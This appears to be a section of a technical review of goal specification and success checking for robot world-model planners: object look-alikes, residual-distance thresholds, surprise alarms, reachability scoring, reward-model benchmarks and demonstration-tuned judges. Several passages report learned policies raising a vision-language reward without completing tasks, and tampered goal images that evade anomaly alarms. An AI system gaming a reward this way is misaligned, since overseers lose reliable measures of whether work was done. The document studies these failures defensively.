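The argument for giving goals as pictures is that they can carry more detail than words. Gao and colleagues give the example of an instruction to put a green star towards a green circle, which doesn't specify exactly where the star should go or what to do about blocks in the way. *π0.7* (2026) argues that subgoal images can often make the objective clearer than words do. Its general-purpose robot model receives generated images from several camera views along with an instruction. On SLIM, image goals did much better than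 language goals in pushing, even with the same world model and planner.

A goal given as a sentence, however, can specify what matters. For example, "put the red mug in the corner" identifies the mug as the thing to move. This helps only if the score depends on the wording, and the scores from the reward models that accepted the wrong drawer mostly did not.

For tasks in which a substitution would do harm, it seems sensible to supply both a photograph of the real scene, to show the exact arrangement, and a sentence that names the object to move. The software can then look for the named object before it starts planning. The sentence adds less protection if the image was generated from it, because the generator may have added the missing mug to the picture.

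In the table, "inference" means that the look-alike follows from how the goal works and that the cited experiments didn't test it with a missing object.

| Goal type | Typical look-alike | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the same scene | A similar object in the missing one's place, if the photograph doesn't show that object elsewhere | Inference, from the worked example |
| Photograph from another scene | A similar object, or something that covers the unfamiliar background | Inference, from invented numbers |
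| Generated or edited image | The nearest attainable scene to one with a painted-in object or an impossible pose | Gao and colleagues observed vanishing and deformed objects; the planner's response is inference |
| Masked or object-only goal | Another object, the gripper or a covered lens over the masked spot | Inference, from the worked example |
| Target position or point cloud | An object of the same shape, or a compromise between several arm poses | Oberweger and colleagues measured a cost of averaging on one of four tasks; the substitution is inference |
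| Sentence turned into a target embedding | Unknown for absent objects | Strohm and colleagues found that the planner follows the named colour, but not where it goes when that colour is absent |
| Similarity between image and sentence | The right words in the wrong combination | CLIP's weakness is well documented; its effect on a robot is inference |
| Instruction to a policy | The usual movement, towards whatever object is there | *ConflictVLA-Bench*, on eight models, with absent objects and other faults combined |
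| Absence of an object | The object hidden, covered or just outside the view | Inference, with related cases of blocked cameras |

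## Recognising an impossible goal and checking the result

When the goal is a sentence, software can look for the named object before the arm moves. A photograph doesn't name an object, so the most readily available warning sign is the residual distance, which is how far the camera image still is from the photograph when the planner has finished. If this distance is large, the goal may have been impossible, and the robot could stop and call for help. The planner already computes the distance, so the test takes almost no extra computation. However, a limit on the distance flags some achievable goals as impossible and misses some impossible ones.

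### A limit on the residual distance

Consider the photograph that shows only the red mug, with the same invented numbers as before. Suppose the light has dimmed since it was taken, changing every patch by 0.05.

| Final scene | Residual distance |
|---|---|
| Red mug exactly at A | 0 |
| Red mug one patch to the right of A | 6 |
| Red mug exactly at A, in dimmer light | 12.8 |
| Red mug missing, blue mug at A | 1.8 |
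| Red mug missing, nothing moved | 12 |

In the first three rows, the blue mug is out of view. A limit of 1 rejects the blue mug at A, but also rejects the red mug when it is slightly out of place or the light has changed. A limit of 13 accepts all five scenes, including the one where the robot did nothing. No limit accepts the red mug in all three rows and rejects the blue one. A lighting change of only 0.008 per patch would give the right mug a larger residual than the wrong one.

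Checking where the mismatch occurs helps a little, because dimmer light spreads it over the whole image, while a blue mug instead of the red one concentrates it in six patches. But a red mug one patch out of place also produces a concentrated mismatch, and a larger one than the blue mug does.

Engineers could record the residuals of 100 successful runs and choose a limit that 95 of the runs pass. That keeps false alarms near 5% as long as conditions stay the same. It doesn't control how many look-alikes get through, because the calculation includes no look-alikes.

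Conditions often change, and this can greatly affect the distance between embeddings. Bhosikar and colleagues rendered LeWM's two-jointed arm in the same pose as in a recorded frame, but with the floor's chequered pattern slightly shifted. The squared distance between the two embeddings was 223. A real arm movement of 0.4 radians, about eight times the task's tolerance, gave only 193. Any limit that rejects this arm movement would therefore also reject a perfect pose on the shifted floor. When goal images were rendered this way, the planner's success rate also fell from 56% to between 27% and 30%. The experiment changed the background rather than the lighting, but a limit on the distance can't separate either kind of change from a real error.

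### Why a large residual says so little

On Push-T, a large residual mostly doesn't show how badly the run went, because LeWM's distance levels off after small shifts of the block. A 16-pixel shift already produces 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and a 32-pixel shift produces 88%.

A run succeeds if the block ends within about 9 pixels of its target. A block that misses by 16 pixels is off by less than twice that tolerance, but the scene's distance from the goal is already more than half that of a completely unrelated scene. For blocks that end 40, 80 and 150 pixels away, the distances mostly fall within the last 12% of the range, where the block's angle or the pusher's position can easily outweigh the difference. The planner squares the distances, which changes the 59% and 88% to 35% and 77% but doesn't separate scenes that had the same distance before.

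A residual near the ceiling could therefore have several causes. The block may have stopped 40 pixels short, or the planner may have stalled on a reachable goal that was too far away for its search. The scene may also contain no block, although such a scene is so unlike LeWM's training data that its embedding could be almost anywhere. Retraining the encoder so that distances follow the true positions, as SCALE does, should make large residuals more informative but wouldn't make a blue mug at A easier to detect.

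### Prediction surprise

LeWM's surprise measure could serve as another alarm. Surprise is the error in predicting the next embedding, which LeWM is trained to minimise and which can be measured again during the run. It rises if the mug slips out of the gripper or somebody moves it.

This error does not involve the goal, because the world model predicts only the results of actions. The goal image is not a result of any action the robot has taken, so there is no prediction to compare it with. Bhosikar and colleagues confirmed the alarm's limits by altering images on Push-T. At a 5% false-positive rate, the alarm flagged every clip with a single altered camera frame, but only about half of those with all frames altered consistently. When they altered the goal image instead, the planner pursued the wrong block position and the alarm had no error to measure.

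If someone removes the mug before the run begins, the effect is the same as altering the goal image. Surprise could even be lowest when object substitution goes well, because the arm carries the blue mug smoothly to A, as the world model predicted. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal image with the first camera image as a defence against tampering, but they haven't tested it. Detecting a missing mug this way would take more than the distance between the two images' embeddings, because that distance is also large at the start of many feasible tasks.

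### Scoring what is attainable in time

A more direct approach is to train a network to judge whether the goal is attainable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, added such a network to LeWM and called the method RC-aux. The network takes a starting embedding z, a target embedding z′ and a budget of h steps, and outputs a score between 0 and 1:

R(z, z′, h)

The training labels come from recordings. If one frame comes eight steps after another in the same recording, the label is 1 for a budget of ten steps and 0 for a budget of five. Since the same pair of frames gets both labels, the network can't succeed by checking whether two frames look like they belong together. If the frames come from different recordings, the label is 0 for every budget. Li and colleagues also train the network on predicted embeddings, because the planner will apply it to them.

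During planning, the software scores every intermediate step of a candidate plan by whether the goal is attainable in the steps that remain, and keeps the highest score, R. It then changes the plan's cost from C to

C · max(m, 1 − λR)

where λ sets the strength of the correction and m is a small number that keeps the cost above zero. With λ at 0.85, a plan with a score of 1 has its cost cut by 85%, or down to the floor that m sets. A plan with a score of 0 keeps its original cost.

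Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a LeWM that had received the same amount of extra training. The success rates were:

| Task | LeWM with extra training | RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| Two rooms | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reaching | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Moving a cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| Push-T | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The gains on the reaching and cube tasks are smaller than the variation between groups of test episodes. Much of the improvement came from how training changed the embeddings and predictions. With the correction switched off during planning, RC-aux still scored 74.8% on the wall task and 93.2% in the two rooms.

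RC-aux has no threshold below which it rejects a goal. If the red mug is missing and every plan scores 0, the planner ranks the plans as it would without the correction. The correction could also make substitution more likely. When a predicted scene has the blue mug almost at A, the scene's embedding may be so close to the goal's that the network gives it a high score, which makes the planner favour that plan more.

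The network might work better as a test before the robot acts. The software could score the goal from the current camera image with the largest budget, and reject the goal if the score is very low. If some training recordings show a table with the red mug and others show a table without it, a frame without the mug rarely comes before a frame with it in the same recording, so the network could learn that the mug doesn't appear from nowhere. If every recording contains the mug, the network has no such examples to learn from.

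Such a test would also refuse some feasible goals. A goal that takes more steps than the largest training budget would score as low as an impossible one. Frames from different recordings are labelled 0, although many are reachable from one another. Li and colleagues therefore describe the score as measuring what the recordings support rather than what is possible. They measured how often the planner reached its goals, but testing refusals would also require impossible goals.

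### Rejecting generated subgoals that jump

If a video model generates the goal images, software can check them before the robot follows them. CLOVER, a 2024 system from Bu and colleagues, plans by generating eight future frames from the current camera image and an instruction. It then measures the cosine distance between the embeddings of consecutive frames, which is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. This distance was typically below 0.2 in sensible plans but often jumped above 1 in broken ones, so CLOVER generates a new plan if any distance exceeds 1.

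On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot gets five instructions in a row, CLOVER completed 3.53 of them on average. Bu and colleagues report a gain of 0.44 from having the robot move on to the next subgoal once its distance from the current one is within 0.02, rather than after a fixed number of steps. They report that rejecting broken plans helped further. The distance limit depends heavily on the encoder. With CLIP's embeddings and a limit of 0.002, to suit their narrower range, the average fell to 1.63.

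A painted-in mug would probably pass the check on jumps, because if the video model adds the red mug to all eight frames, consecutive frames agree. The check starts with the first generated frame, so it doesn't include the camera image, where the mug is missing. Adding the camera image to the sequence would be easy, but a limit chosen to catch badly broken videos may be too loose to catch one extra mug. Once the plan has passed, only the 0.02 limit can stop the robot from accepting a stand-in. If the blue mug leaves a distance larger than that, the robot keeps trying to reach the subgoal. Otherwise, it moves on.

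### Judging the finished run

A check after the run only has to establish whether the robot did the task, not predict what is possible. It can also use a different network from the planner's, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. Reward models are the obvious candidates, although Robometer could hardly tell the right drawer from the wrong one. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 reward models and general vision-language models on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The failures in the videos arose naturally while learned policies controlled the robots.

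Four suites separate success from things that usually accompany it:

- In Action–Effect, the robot makes the right motion without the result, such as wiping a table while the stain remains.
- In Semantic/Ordered Constraint, it handles the wrong object, uses the wrong destination, leaves something out or works in the wrong order.
- In Persistence/Reversal, it achieves something and then undoes it.
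- In Visibility, a camera misses the part of the scene that decides the matter.

For the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites, Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed runs each model scored at least as high as the median completed run of the same task. Flora-Rewarder did best with 3%, compared with 6% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer. The worst were TOPReward with 56% and VLAC-8B with 72%. The difference between 3% and 9% is only two videos, but the gap between these three models and the other two is too large to be due to chance.

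Robometer's 9% looks much better than its results on the drawers, perhaps partly because the suites include many kinds of failure, and some, such as an uncleaned stain or an unflipped switch, are easier to judge from an image than the wrong drawer being open. The policies in these videos also hadn't trained against Robometer's scores, and Liang and colleagues themselves argue that a score has to be more faithful the harder a robot optimises it. The best scores are already useful for sorting runs after they end. All the runs in the top tenth by Robometer's score had completed the task, compared with 47% in a random selection.

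Putting an object in the wrong place is the failure in the videos that most resembles object substitution. Liang and colleagues marked 54 moments when such a placement set the task back, and checked whether each model's score fell. General vision-language models that compared the images before and after detected between 4% and 35% of these setbacks. This was at most 4 percentage points above the rate at which they reported setbacks elsewhere, so the wrong placement itself made little difference. When the robot dropped something or failed to release it properly, the difference was 10 to 36 points. Robometer responded to wrong placements more clearly, at 19 points above its usual rate, but no model detected more than half of them. A dropped mug is visibly a mistake, whereas a mug set down neatly in the wrong place can look like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.

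Some scores also depend on how much time has passed. In one run, a robot putting books back knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores for this run. Five fell almost to zero, but two ended higher than before the accident. A common accuracy measure, the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful runs, can't reveal this dependence on time, because a clock would get a perfect result without any video.

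### When the view doesn't settle the question

Liang and colleagues tested 26 models on the same runs filmed by two cameras, one that showed the decisive part and one that didn't. They averaged two F1 scores for each model, one for recognising progress and one for recognising setbacks, where 1 is perfect. This average was lower with the poorer view for 24 of the models. It fell from 0.570 to 0.441 for RynnValue-8B, but by only 0.040 for Flora-Rewarder.

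A further 22 videos did not show the task. Six of seven vision-language models still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps when they compared pairs of images. The prompt forced them to choose between progress and setback, which explains part of this result. When the same models scored a whole video, they gave nearly constant scores. That is more sensible, but a constant score could mean either that the robot is standing still or that the camera points the wrong way. None of the models, as tested, could answer that the evidence was insufficient.

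Extra cameras can supply the missing view, but a model also needs a way to decline to answer. Liang and colleagues mention ProgressLM, which can reply "unanswerable" when a scene doesn't match its reference demonstration. They consider this the wrong signal for a hidden view, but it may be close to the right one for a missing mug, because the reference shows an object that the scene doesn't contain.

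### Improving a judge with a few demonstrations

Vision-language models often mark a task as successful before it is finished. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used one as the only source of reward while a simulated robot learned to fit a nut onto a peg. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. In pick-and-place tasks, the model often marked the task as successful as soon as the robot picked up the object.

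Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model as it is and rewrites its instruction. A person supplies a few demonstrations, typically three to ten, and marks where each one succeeds. The software cuts every demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive moments, so most clips show an unfinished task. Another vision-language model looks at the judge's mistakes and proposes a new wording. The software keeps the wording if it improves

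TNR + 0.01 · TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. It repeats this 100 times.

The weighting reflects how much damage false successes do in training, but it gives 1.00 to a judge that always answers "no" and only 0.99 to one that accepts every success and wrongly accepts 2% of the unfinished clips. The search can get stuck on the first kind of judge, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result. They report that robots learned better with the rewritten instructions than with other vision-language rewards across several simulated tasks, and that the method also worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot.

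This reduces premature successes, but it may not catch a substituted object. Every negative clip shows the right object partway through the task, so a wording such as "the mug must rest in the corner with the gripper open" could get a perfect score without mentioning the colour. Liang and colleagues make the same point about trained judges, which can reject only the kinds of failure that their negative examples cover, unless the instruction rules out the others. One could add a few recordings in which a person puts the blue mug in the corner and marks the result as a failure.

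### Tracking objects and limiting movement

Even a good judge of images can't tell apart two mugs of the same make and colour, but software that follows each object from frame to frame can, provided it doesn't lose track of them. It might record that the mug now at A started the run at B, where the other mug belonged. Liang and colleagues mention a reward, SPARTA, that uses tracked outlines of objects to measure progress, and they note that it responds to changes that a comparison of whole images averages away. Verifying identity is a different use of such tracks, and it may fail because the gripper hides part of the mug just when the mug moves, which can lead the software to confuse two objects.

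Tracking also has to connect the photograph with the current scene. If the cameras have run continuously since someone took the photograph, the software could have tracked the red mug out of the kitchen door and recorded that it is gone. If the robot was off in the meantime, the software can only match the mug by its appearance, and it would accept a replacement of the same model.

A list of things that may move is simpler, because the software doesn't have to recognise the missing mug. Suppose the list contains only the red mug, and everything else must stay within 2 cm of its starting place. Carrying the blue mug to A then breaks the rule, however well the resulting image matches the goal. Since a latent-distance planner takes a new camera image after every movement or two, the software could stop the arm soon after the blue mug starts to move. It couldn't easily reject the plan in advance,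 because the world model predicts embeddings rather than the positions of separate objects.

The limit needs to be looser than the 1 mm that Luo and colleagues tried on the drawers, which would interrupt most good runs, and their re-rendering repair is available only in a simulator. The list must also cover objects that enter the view, or the robot could fetch a second blue mug from a drawer without moving anything that was on the table.

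Thea, another system that Liang and colleagues mention, checks an image against a written condition, reports the task as successful, failed or still in progress, and gives its evidence. For the mugs, the condition could be that the red mug is in the far right corner and the blue mug is where it was. Someone has to write the part about the blue mug, because neither the photograph nor an instruction to move the red mug specifies which other objects must stay put.

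### Contact and force

Checking whether a gripper is holding an object can be easier by touch than with a camera. The gripper's fingers stop 8 cm apart when they close on an 8 cm mug, but meet when they close on nothing. A sensor in the wrist would register about 3 newtons when the arm lifts a 300-gram mug. Either reading would reveal that the gripper is empty, even if it blocks the camera's view of the mug's place or has stopped in front of its target. The same readings could distinguish a cube in the gripper from one a few millimetres away, which LeWM represents almost identically. Liang and colleagues note that researchers have also used maps of touch to measure progress.

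The planner's distance doesn't include these measurements, so a look-alike image doesn't help the robot pass such a test. But a blue mug of the same model has the same width and weight, so the fingers can confirm only that the arm is holding a mug. The software still needs a camera or a track to establish which mug it is.
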